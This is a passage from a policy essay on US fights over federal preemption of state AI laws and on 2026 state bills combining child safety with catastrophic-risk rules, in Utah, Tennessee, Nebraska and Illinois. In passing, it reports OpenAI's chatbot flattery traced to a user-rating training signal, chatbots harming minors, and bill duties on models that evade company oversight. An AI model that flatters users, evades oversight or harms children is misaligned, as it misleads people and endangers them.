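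Even so, campaigners against catastrophic risk benefited greatly from it. Nobody had offered to exempt laws on frontier models, and California had not yet enacted SB 53. If the carve-outs had satisfied Senator Blackburn, whose stated concerns were children, artists and conservatives, the deal would have put laws like SB 53 at risk for five years.

### Exempting children and overriding the rest

The moratorium's supporters learned from its collapse. Nearly all later proposals offered something to its most effective opponents in 2025, usually by exempting child safety or moving it into a federal law. The table compares these proposals with the two versions that failed.

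| Proposal | Harms that federal rules would address | State laws at risk | State laws left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | None | AI laws generally, for ten years | No exemption for child safety |
| Cruz–Blackburn deal, June 2025 | None | AI laws generally, for five years | Children's online safety, artists' likeness |
| Trump's executive order, December 2025 | None directly | Any AI law the administration finds onerous | Child safety, data centres and state purchasing, but only in a later recommendation to Congress |
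| White House framework, March 2026 | Harm to children, fraud, digital copies of people | Rules on AI development, on lawful uses of AI, and on developers' liability for users | General laws on children, fraud and consumers; zoning; states' own use of AI |
| Blackburn draft, March 2026 | Mainly harm to children, artists and chatbot users | State AI frameworks, to an uncertain extent | Possibly many laws on bias audits and transparency |
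| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Catastrophic risk, effects on workers | Laws specifically on developing AI models, for three years | Laws on using or deploying AI |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Catastrophic risk | State AI laws, scope unpublished | Unpublished |

President Trump signed the executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. In it, he singles out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", objecting that the ban may force AI models to give false results to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. This objection assumes that the results were true to begin with. If a hiring tool has copied a firm's old prejudices, correcting its scores would make them more accurate.

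Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The commerce secretary had 90 days to list the most onerous state laws. States on the list would lose some of their remaining federal broadband money. The Senate had rejected a very similar funding penalty five months earlier. Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override the states' standards.

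The order does not mention catastrophic risk, but it still reaches laws that address it. It directed the commerce secretary to look for state laws that unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information, and a federal reporting standard could replace the incident reports that frontier AI laws require.

The child-safety exemption limits only a recommendation to Congress that two of Trump's advisers were to write. It does not stop the task force from suing over a state's child-safety law or the commerce secretary from listing one. In early 2026, the White House wrote to Utah to oppose a bill that combined child protection with catastrophic risk.

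Those advisers' recommendation became the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 20 March. Nearly every concession in it would benefit a group that had fought the moratorium or might fight the next one. Parents' groups would get federal age checks and a duty on AI services to reduce the risk of self-harm among minors. Artists might get a federal law against unauthorised copies of their voice and likeness. Towns that dislike data centres would keep their zoning powers, and state governments would keep control over their own use of AI.

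The other members of the 2025 coalition got much less. Unions got training programmes and federal studies of changes in work. Civil-rights groups got no rule against discrimination. For people worried about catastrophe, the White House proposed that national-security agencies learn enough to understand frontier models and plan for any concerns, partly by consulting the developers. It also proposed that Congress bar the states from regulating AI development and create no new body to regulate AI.

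Even the protected groups might not keep every state law they rely on. The framework preserves state laws "of general applicability", including laws to protect children. A ban on child sexual abuse images clearly qualifies, because it applies regardless of how an image was made. A state law about companion chatbots applies only to AI, so a company could argue that it doesn't qualify.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds similar problems elsewhere. The White House wanted to stop states from penalising a developer for a third party's unlawful conduct, but ordinary product-liability law often does something similar. A car manufacturer, for example, would be liable for brakes that failed above the speed limit, even though speeding is illegal, because everyone knows that people speed. The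 White House also wanted to protect uses of AI that would be lawful without it. Bank staff may lawfully refuse a loan, so the firm's lawyers ask whether this protection would override state rules on automated lending decisions. They considered the override modest by the administration's earlier standards and thought Congress very unlikely to adopt it soon.

### A conservative bill and the case for separate laws

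Blackburn published her own preemptive bill two days before the framework appeared. The nearly 300-page TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would give "children, creators, conservatives, and communities" the protections she had said in 2025 that Congress must pass before preempting state laws. According to IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*, the bill takes its children's provisions from the Kids Online Safety Act and its copyright provisions from the NO FAKES Act, both of which she had previously introduced. An earlier summary from her office, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes a duty of care that would require AI developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users and assess how their products contribute to psychological, physical, financial and exploitative harms.

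In April, Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office reported that her bill had support from conservative leaders, advocates for artists and campaigners for children's safety (*Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, 2026). These supporters are roughly the Republican side of the coalition against the moratorium, and they now support a federal rulebook. The bill's effect on the state laws that other coalition members support is unclear. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, says that many state laws on bias audits and transparency may survive under a general clause preserving other laws. Civil-rights groups might therefore lose less under this conservative bill than under the bipartisan one that followed.

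*AI and Kids’ Safety Need Separate Solutions, Not New Problems*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, uses the draft to argue against combining subjects. ITIF mainly objects that the bill adds old disputes about the internet to a law on AI. The bill includes the Kids Online Safety Act, which covers social media and other online services, and a clause ending Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Ending it would affect anyone who runs a forum. ITIF thinks parts of the children's package, such as parental controls and more openness about recommendation systems, would do real good, but that they get less scrutiny and are less likely to pass when combined with unrelated proposals.

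That last point is sound and doesn't depend on ITIF's general preference for light regulation. A senator who likes the parental controls but wants to keep Section 230 has to accept both or reject both. A senator who wanted rules on frontier models but distrusted age checks would face the same choice. ITIF also objects to the duty of care, which it finds vague and possibly unconstitutional, and to the ban on AI companions for minors, which it says would take away useful tools. Those objections would remain if each provision had its own bill. So splitting the package would make some parts easier to pass, but would not win over people who dislike the parts that bind companies most.

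### The price of Democratic votes

A preemption law outside the budget process needs Democratic votes in the Senate, and child safety alone was unlikely to win enough of them. Later proposals offered rules on catastrophic risk. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to co-sponsor a bill that would override state laws, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts finally agreed, and wrote that the announcement of the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her.

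They published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the bargain. States could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In exchange, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. The draft defines catastrophe with much the same thresholds as California's law. Violations would cost up to $1 million a day.

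*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, presents this as raising the best state rules to a national standard, with third-party audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections. State attorneys general would help enforce it. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal, while California would lose one law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks. White House support was doubtful because it had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

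On paper, the draft gave safety groups much of what they wanted and a reason to leave the coalition, but several stayed. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the override a "generational mistake". He objected that it would turn federal law from a floor, which states can exceed, into a ceiling, which they cannot exceed even if a new danger appears the following year. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophe and loss of control but opposed the override, partly because states had done far more for children and consumers.

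These refusals are the best evidence that the coalition had become more than a tactical alliance, since both groups turned down a federal law on their own main subject. They also had selfish reasons to refuse, because three years is a long freeze in AI and a state legislature can act in a few months while Congress stalls. LawAI wanted to fix the draft instead of rejecting it. It argued that without a proper statute, the government was left with legally doubtful powers that were not designed for frontier AI and gave affected companies no due process.

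Trahan and Obernolte hoped to separate the agendas by having the federal government regulate how models are developed and leaving states to regulate how they are used. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) rejects this division, arguing that developers control the training data, later adjustments to a model and its safety techniques, so biased or dangerous models are fixed during development.

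The flattery episode at OpenAI, which the company traced partly to a training signal based on users' ratings, supports ARI's position. Under the June draft, a state could probably still have barred companies from offering such a chatbot to children, but it might not have been able to forbid that kind of training signal. It could also have required an employer to audit a hiring tool, but a rule about how the vendor trains the tool might have been preempted. The closer the technical link between everyday harms and catastrophes, the harder it is to preempt the rules on one and leave the rules on the other in place.

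Civil-rights groups objected that the draft left them out. "Leaving civil rights behind is unacceptable," said Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, quoted in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). Route Fifty also reports that ARI published a letter from more than 200 state lawmakers of both parties, from 42 states, opposing any preemption. State lawmakers may be the hardest members of the coalition to win over with exemptions, because a parents' group can accept an exemption for children's laws, but a legislator who wants to keep making laws loses some authority with every override.

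The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group that opposes the draft, also commissioned polls in the two main sponsors' districts. According to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*, 56% of Obernolte's constituents opposed "efforts to weaken California's AI laws governing catastrophic risk", and 63% of Trahan's felt the same way about local laws. Few people will say they favour weakening a law against catastrophe, and the question did not mention the federal duties that would replace it. The group chose to ask Californians about catastrophic risk, although its director, Sacha Haworth, complained publicly that the draft traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection.

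Obernolte and Trahan's next bill was narrower. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that they and four colleagues proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk at the largest developers. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, praised it for covering only a handful of companies.

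The Senate draft went further on catastrophic risk and also left out other subjects. In September John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating it with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the terms, which Reuters had obtained from aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, although nobody had published the wording.

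Blackburn's duty of care covered harm to chatbot users, while the Senate negotiators' version covered mass harm. Cruz described the subject as biological and nuclear threats. He had cancelled an earlier committee session, saying he wanted to focus on children's safety, which meant the two subjects were handled separately. If a children's bill passes first, child-safety groups will have less reason to resist a later override, unless it threatens their state laws. If the override comes first, they may need the AI-safety groups again.

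Neither track got far before the elections. In mid-September, when Trump still opposed regulation, Roll Call published *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). By the end of the month, the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before election day was a fairly weak one on AI's electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

### Allies on the right and doubts on the left

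Much conservative support for AI rules comes from groups that were already fighting social media companies. The Alliance for a Better Future brought several of them together in March 2026. Its policy council includes the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, and its chair comes from American Compass, a conservative economic think tank. In *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech* (Macias, 2026), the alliance's chief executive, Janet Kelly, says that AI should have "American values, not just Silicon Valley values". The group planned to spend at least $10 million that year and launched with a video of parents testifying to Congress about children harmed by chatbots.

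Kelly's alliance could reach Republicans who would ignore a computer scientist. It speaks for children, workers and creators, and its launch message did not mention extinction or discrimination. A safety group that wanted to work with it would have to decide how much to say about those topics. Heritage and the Leadership Conference are unlikely to agree on a law about biased hiring, but they could still oppose the same chatbot company. The two can work in parallel much more easily than they could sign a joint list of demands.

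The main fear on the left is that a broad "AI safety" label changes what coalition members ask for. Brian Chen, policy director at Data & Society, a research institute in New York, gave this warning soon after Britain's AI Safety Summit. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen 2023) starts from a speech by Kamala Harris, then vice president, who defined AI safety to include threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. Chen thought this definition was clever politics, but he expected it to turn arguments about power into arguments about procedure.

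Chen takes an example from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. President Truman's administration described protecting Black Americans from white mobs as a "right to safety" from lawless violence. This framing directed reform towards more professional police and more regular procedures, and in Murakawa's account it helped make lawful violence look legitimate and prisons grow. Chen feared that "safe AI" would similarly leave activists with audits and risk assessments but no way to challenge constant surveillance or the decline of workers' power.

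The frontier laws partly support Chen's argument, since their reporting rules give workers no say over whether an employer uses AI. But Chen predicted that a broad definition of safety would absorb the ethics agenda, and the definition has mostly narrowed since then. The mid-2026 drafts use the language of safety only for catastrophe, and the British and American governments have dropped the word from the names of their AI institutes. The groups that fought the moratorium did not need the word either, because they were asking Congress to let states make laws, including laws on surveillance and work that Chen might want.

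An alliance against preemption can therefore be fairly specific, because "leave the states alone" is a precise demand. Its position becomes vaguer when members have to say what federal law should contain. In June, the civil-rights groups complained that a bill presented as a national answer to AI did not address their concerns, and the coalition's earlier success did not oblige its other members to insist that it do so.

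### Money and the midterms

Both sides also tried to win support in Congress by spending on elections. Leading the Future, the larger network of super PACs (committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), wants light regulation and one national rulebook in place of state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. Its rival, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), each network runs one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans, and AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 congressional seats.

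The largest contest was the June primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's frontier AI law, sought the Democratic nomination. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Both leading candidates wanted regulation, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters did.

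After that the industry's network grew cautious. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found from federal election records that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated public anger about data centres and about AI systems "that say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". Claypool treats everyday harms and extinction as reasons for the same dislike of the industry, and bundling might work this way if voters don't separate them. But nobody in these races tested that, and the clearest evidence of what moved voters was about data centres.

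Among competitive general elections, Leading the Future spent the most on South Carolina's Senate race, where it put $4.8 million behind the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. As with the Pennsylvania petition, a politician can satisfy such voters by blocking construction, without regulating the AI models that run in the data centres.

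Most of the Republicans backed by either network lost, including those Public First supported. In a good year for Democrats, those losses are weak evidence about AI, but their consequences may matter more than their causes. Campaigners had kept regulation from becoming a party issue partly by working with Republicans such as Blackburn, and they now have fewer Republican allies than they spent money to elect. If a Democratic majority makes AI rules part of its quarrel with Trump, regulation may become a party issue despite both networks' heavy spending to prevent that.

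Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, but Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, although not an end to the patchwork of state laws. Unpassed bills will lapse when the current Congress ends, so the FRONTIER Act would have to be reintroduced. Any new law will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and in the Senate it will probably need some Republican votes to reach 60.

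That leaves an obvious trade, in which Trump gets an override of state laws and Democrats get duties on companies. The White House has already made an offer to child-safety groups, and the FRONTIER Act includes one for AI-safety groups. Civil-rights groups have the least to lose by holding out, because neither offer includes them. They may also have more influence over the majority now than when Republicans wrote the drafts.

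## What happened to bills that combined the two

While Congress argued over how many state AI laws to override, legislators in several states tried to pass laws covering both everyday harms and catastrophic risks. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* describes such bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Each would have required the largest AI companies to publish plans for preventing catastrophes and for protecting children from chatbots.

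None of the four bills became law in the 2026 sessions. During the same months, Illinois passed a law on only catastrophic risk and Nebraska passed one on chatbots, so combining the two subjects may have contributed to the bills' failure. But three of the four were in Republican-led states, where the White House was pressing legislators to leave AI companies alone, and by July 2026 no Republican-led state had passed a law on catastrophic risk by itself either.

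### One plan for two dangers

The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026) shows the design most clearly. It covers two kinds of company. A large frontier developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and, with its affiliates, earns at least $500 million a year. A large chatbot provider earns at least $25 million a year and runs a chatbot that minors are likely to use and that has at least a million monthly users. Some companies, such as OpenAI, would be both.

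The frontier developer has to manage catastrophic risk, which the bill defines much as California's SB 53 does. The chatbot provider has to manage "child safety risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that the chatbot will treat a minor in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress. Under this definition, no one has to prove that a chatbot has intentions.

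The duties then run as follows:

1. The company writes a "public safety and child protection plan", publishes it and follows it. A frontier developer explains how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what precautions it then takes and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It also covers models that it uses only internally, including the risk that one gets around the company's oversight. A chatbot provider explains how it assesses and reduces the risks to children. Both describe how they use outside assessors.
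2. Before or when it launches a new or substantially changed model, the company publishes a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played in them.
3. The company reports serious incidents to the state's attorney general within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident with a frontier model threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.
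4. Every three months, a large frontier developer sends the attorney general a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models.
5. The company may not make materially false statements about these risks or about its compliance, and it may not punish employees who report dangers or violations.

The two halves of the bill share a reporting system, a ban on false statements and protections for whistleblowers. If a company's chatbot drove a 15-year-old to self-harm and somebody later stole the weights of its newest model, the company would report both events to the same office, giving the date of each, the reason it qualifies and a short description. The risk assessments are separate because the two kinds of testing need different experts. The bill therefore combines roughly the remedies that work for both kinds of harm. It leaves out age checks and limits on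 training, which each work for only one.

A frontier developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and a chatbot provider up to $50,000. Read literally, the bill would also apply the higher limit to a frontier developer that broke the rules on children.

The bill does not say how safe a model or a chatbot has to be. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that campaigns for rules on advanced AI, told Nebraska's senators that companies should write their own safety standards and be open about them, "so we can hold them to their own promises" (Nebraska Legislature, *AI safety regulations considered*). A company could therefore comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. The drafters relied on embarrassment to prevent that, as California had.

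The other three bills varied the design. The Illinois bill added outside audits of frontier developers. The Tennessee and Utah bills called for two separate plans. Utah's put both duties only on frontier developers, so a company that built a companion chatbot on somebody else's model would have been exempt from its rules on children.

The similarities reflect the bills' shared backers. Doris also endorsed the Utah bill in its sponsor's press release, published by Utah Policy as *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, and explained the Tennessee bill to a state advisory council. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) traces the lobbying. In early January, the Secure AI Project and Encode AI, the youth-led group that had co-written the combined open letter of October 2023, hired the same Nebraska law firm within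 days of each other. LB 1083 appeared on 15 January, and by mid-March the two groups had spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska. Encode also gave $10,000 to the campaign of the Utah bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, days before he introduced it.

This makes it very unlikely that Republican sponsors in three states came up with the same idea independently, though it doesn't show who drafted the texts. The newspaper stresses the groups' ties to Democratic donors, noting that the Secure AI Project's leader, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy. The Project replied that it supports legislators of both parties.

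### Utah: a unanimous committee and a one-line letter

Utah's HB 286 began well. On 27 January, a committee of the Utah House of Representatives (2026) recommended a revised version by 8 votes to 0, with two members absent. The bill's backers had commissioned a poll in which more than 90% of the state's voters supported every part of it, according to Deseret News (2026). Polls commissioned by a bill's backers usually overstate its support, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a result that high.

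On 12 February the White House's Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican leader of the state senate, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The letter gave no legal grounds. A source told Axios that officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill, without offering changes that would make it acceptable. Many people had expected the administration to target Democratic states, because its order against state AI laws had named only Colorado.

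Fiefia brought the bill to the House floor and argued for it with the story of Adam, a teenager who had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. According to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*, the Republican majority leader, Casey Snider, then moved to "circle" the bill, which set it aside, and the House never took a final vote. Legislative trackers are not all reliable on this point, but according to BillTrack50 (2026), the bill was moved on 6 March to the file of bills that did not pass. News reports tend to give the maximum penalty as $3 million, but the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) sets the limit at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

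Jennie DeSerio and eight other parents whose children had died or been harmed asked the governor and legislative leaders to revive all of HB 286, including the half unrelated to children. They called it one of the country's most important AI safety bills. Advocates of bundling hope for this kind of support. But DeSerio's son had died after TikTok sent him a stream of videos about suicide, and HB 286 covered chatbots, not video recommendations. Her support came from a wider distrust of technology companies.

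Legislative leaders objected to the half of the bill that was not about protecting children. House Speaker Mike Schultz said the bill "went well beyond protecting kids" (Deseret News, *Trump White House pressures Utah lawmakers to back off AI transparency law*, 2026). Cullimore complained that it tried to shape a general technology, when Utah's practice was to regulate particular products. Fiefia had insisted in committee that the bill did not touch development. Schultz also told reporters that he understood the administration's unease about states legislating on national security (Cabrera, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*, 2026).

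At the same time, the leaders backed another of Fiefia's bills, HB 438, which dealt only with companion chatbots. It would require hourly reminders to minors that they were not talking to a person, require referrals to crisis services and forbid content that encourages suicide. It passed the House and had cleared a Senate committee by 2 March. Because the two bills had the same sponsor and came before the same leaders in the same session, they offer the cleanest comparison among the four states. They show that Utah's leaders wanted the children's half of the combined bill and not the other half. The leaders' stated reasons suggest that they would not have accepted the other half on its own.

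### Tennessee and Nebraska

Tennessee's HB 1898 advanced furthest. Three House panels approved it without a dissenting vote, and the full House passed it 94–0 on 16 April, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). Doris told the state's AI advisory council that the White House had already reviewed the bill and that the Senate's text incorporated its comments, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026).

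Amendments confined the duties to large companies, tightened the definition of catastrophic risk, replaced full disclosure with public summaries and exempted chatbots in video games and customer service. It is unclear which of these changes the White House had asked for, but it was evidently willing to help revise the bill two months after calling a very similar one in Utah unfixable.

The bill still failed in the Senate. On 15 April, the day before the House vote, the Senate sent its own version back to the Commerce and Labor Committee, and BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) lists it as dead on 24 April. The House's version got no further than a formal first reading in the Senate. No senator had to vote against it or explain why it stopped, so any explanation of its failure is partly guesswork.

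Nobody spoke against Nebraska's LB 1083 at its hearing. Its supporters included the attorney general's office, Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Nebraska Family Alliance and the Nebraska Catholic Conference, backers that a bill on bioweapons alone would have struggled to attract. The committee then approved it 7–0, with an amendment that replaced its entire text. The new text came from another senator's bill and dealt only with human-like chatbots, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026).

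The Nebraska senators' replacement covered only chatbots, but it was not simply a gentler bill. It would have barred minors from human-like chatbots, required age checks and let users sue for up to $10,000 per incident. It also failed, on 17 April, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026).

The chatbot rules that became law came from LB 1185, the mildest of the rival bills. It required disclosures, limits on sexual content for minors and referrals to crisis services, and gave nobody a right to sue. The state's technology industry supported it, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, preferred it to LB 1083. In its letter, CCIA (2026) objected that LB 1083 "incorrectly combines" frontier safety with child safety, which it said needed fundamentally different approaches.

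The objection is reasonable in principle but applies poorly to LB 1083, which gave the two kinds of company different risks to assess and different documents to write. The letter's other complaints, about million-dollar penalties, vague terms and a patchwork of state laws, would have applied equally to two separate bills.

Nebraska's legislators were willing to combine subjects in one bill. They passed the chatbot rules as part of LB 525, a bill on the privacy of farm data. FastDemocracy's *LB 525* (2026) records 49 votes in favour, one for every seat in the state's single chamber. Tanya Storer, the sponsor of LB 1083, and eight colleagues later proposed a study of AI's risks to public safety. Two of the eight had been on the committee that replaced her bill's text, so the replacement looks more like postponement than hostility.

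### Illinois takes the bill apart

Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed the Illinois version, SB 3261, on 3 February. It went to a subcommittee and stayed there. By mid-April it had eleven co-sponsors, one of them a Republican, but FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026) shows a series of extended deadlines and no vote.

In May Edly-Allen took over SB 315, a dormant bill from 2025, and filled it with rules on catastrophic risk alone. The Senate passed it 52–5 on 21 May and the House 110–0 on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. It follows the California and New York laws closely but also requires an annual independent audit, a requirement that came from the combined bill and that neither of the other states had adopted. The Secure AI Project testified for SB 315, so the group was evidently willing to drop the provisions on children when those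 on catastrophic risk could pass on their own.

The children's provisions went into SB 316, sponsored by Laura Ellman, which would require companies to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer users to a crisis line. The Senate passed it on the same day as SB 315, in a package of eight bills that also covered rent-setting software, ticket bots and the use of AI to mark schoolwork. A press release from the Illinois Senate Democrats presents all eight as one plan, but keeping them as separate bills let a senator who disliked one still vote for the other seven.

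The table sets these bills beside the others discussed in this section.

| State | Bill | What it covered | Votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | HB 286 | Catastrophe and children | Committee 8–0 | No final House vote |
| Utah | HB 438 | Companion chatbots | Passed the House | Cleared a Senate committee by 2 March |
| Tennessee | HB 1898 | Catastrophe and children | House 94–0 | Died in the Senate |
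| Nebraska | LB 1083 | Catastrophe and children, then chatbots only | Committee 7–0 for the chatbot text | Failed |
| Nebraska | LB 525 | Chatbots, with farm data | 49 in favour | Law, April 2026 |
| Illinois | SB 3261 | Catastrophe and children | None | Stalled in committee |
| Illinois | SB 3312 | Catastrophe | None | Stalled in committee |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Catastrophe | Senate 52–5, House 110–0 | Law, July 2026 |
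| Illinois | SB 316 | Chatbots and self-harm | Passed the Senate | Sent to the House |
| Connecticut | SB 5 | Frontier developers, automated hiring, AI companions | Passed both chambers | Law, 2026 |
| California | SB 1047 | Catastrophe | Passed both chambers | Vetoed, 2024 |
| California | SB 53 | Catastrophe | Passed both chambers | Law, 2025 |
| California | SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Passed both chambers | Law, 2025 |
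| California | AB 1064 | Children and AI companions | Passed both chambers | Vetoed, 2025 |

### Did the combination sink them?

In Illinois, the combined bill stalled and the separate one, SB 315, passed easily, which looks like the best evidence that combining the two hurt a bill's chances. But an earlier Illinois bill on catastrophic risk alone, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), also stalled. It had the same title as the eventual law, and it went back to the Assignments Committee the day after the Senate passed SB 315. Legislative leaders chose one bill to cover the subject and let the others lapse. SB 315 also had a procedural advantage. It had cleared a committee and its second reading in 2025, so the Senate could finish with it ten days after the new text appeared.

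Party control explains more about what happened to these bills than whether they combined the two kinds of harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a comprehensive frontier AI law, after California and New York, and Democrats control all three. Comparing a combined bill in Republican-controlled Utah with a separate one in Illinois therefore reflects differences between the states as much as between the bills. Some Republicans do support such laws. Only five Illinois senators voted against SB 315, and the chamber's Republican leader, John Curran, became a co-sponsor. He had asked in committee what would stop his next-door neighbour from serving as an auditor, and amendments resolved that concern.

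Republican majorities were in a different position because they could expect pressure from the White House. It opposed Utah's bill outright, and it would probably have objected more strongly to a bill on frontier models alone, which could not have claimed to protect children. Illinois passed its law despite the administration's strong opposition to state rules for AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), but a Democratic governor loses little by defying Trump and may gain from it.

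Combining the subjects may really have hurt company support. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed SB 315. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI favours what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt nearly identical frontier laws until these amount to a national standard. States have different ideas about children and chatbots, so a children's chapter would make the laws diverge. Still, uniformity was not decisive in Illinois. A coalition of start-ups complained that the audits broke the common framework, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, but the bill passed with the audits in it.

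Lack of time mattered in some states. Utah's legislature had about three weeks left when the White House letter arrived, and the Tennessee Senate's version ended eight days after the House vote. It is a poor explanation in Nebraska, because in February Storer had made LB 1083 her priority bill for the session.

One combined law, Connecticut's SB 5, did pass. *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* (Duball and White, 2026) describes it as a compromise that took three years and followed a veto threat against an earlier version. The law combines duties for frontier developers with rules on automated employment decisions and a ban on AI companions for minors. Its frontier provisions are more limited than those in the four bills. They mainly require developers to give employees an anonymous way to report risks and to keep company leaders informed. Still, SB 5 shows that a legislature can pass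 both agendas in one law.

In the Republican-led states, the children's provisions did not get the catastrophic-risk provisions passed into law. Utah's leaders and Nebraska's committee separated the two and kept the children's part. But combined bills won unanimous votes for rules on catastrophic risk in a Utah committee and in the whole Tennessee House, and it is hard to believe that frontier rules alone would have got that far. Combining the two also did little harm to children, because separate chatbot bills were moving through the Utah and Nebraska legislatures anyway. These are only four bills from one year, with the same backers in at least three states, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Campaigners would learn more from a vote on a frontier-only bill in a Republican-led legislature than from a vote on another combined one.

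### California's separate track

California kept the two subjects in separate bills, and its results were also mixed. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a catastrophic-risk bill, in 2024. It had no children's provisions, so they can't explain the veto. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and let the attorney general sue over catastrophic harm. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, mainly requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents.

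The bills on children followed a similar course. In October 2025 Newsom signed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that users are talking to a machine, keep a protocol for users with suicidal thoughts, and remind minors to take breaks. That month he vetoed AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act, which would have kept many companion chatbots away from children altogether. The Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, responded with a model bill for other states that would bar minors from AI companions (EPPC's *Model Legislation*).

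In both pairs, the governor signed the bill that mostly required openness and procedures from companies, and vetoed the one that would have restricted the product or exposed companies to larger claims. Nebraska's choice of LB 1185 over its stricter rival fits the same pattern. This pattern suggests that the four combined bills should have been easy to pass, since they too mostly required openness. Their failure is a further reason to think that the politics of 2026 in Republican states mattered more than the number of subjects the bills covered.

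### Why children and not discrimination

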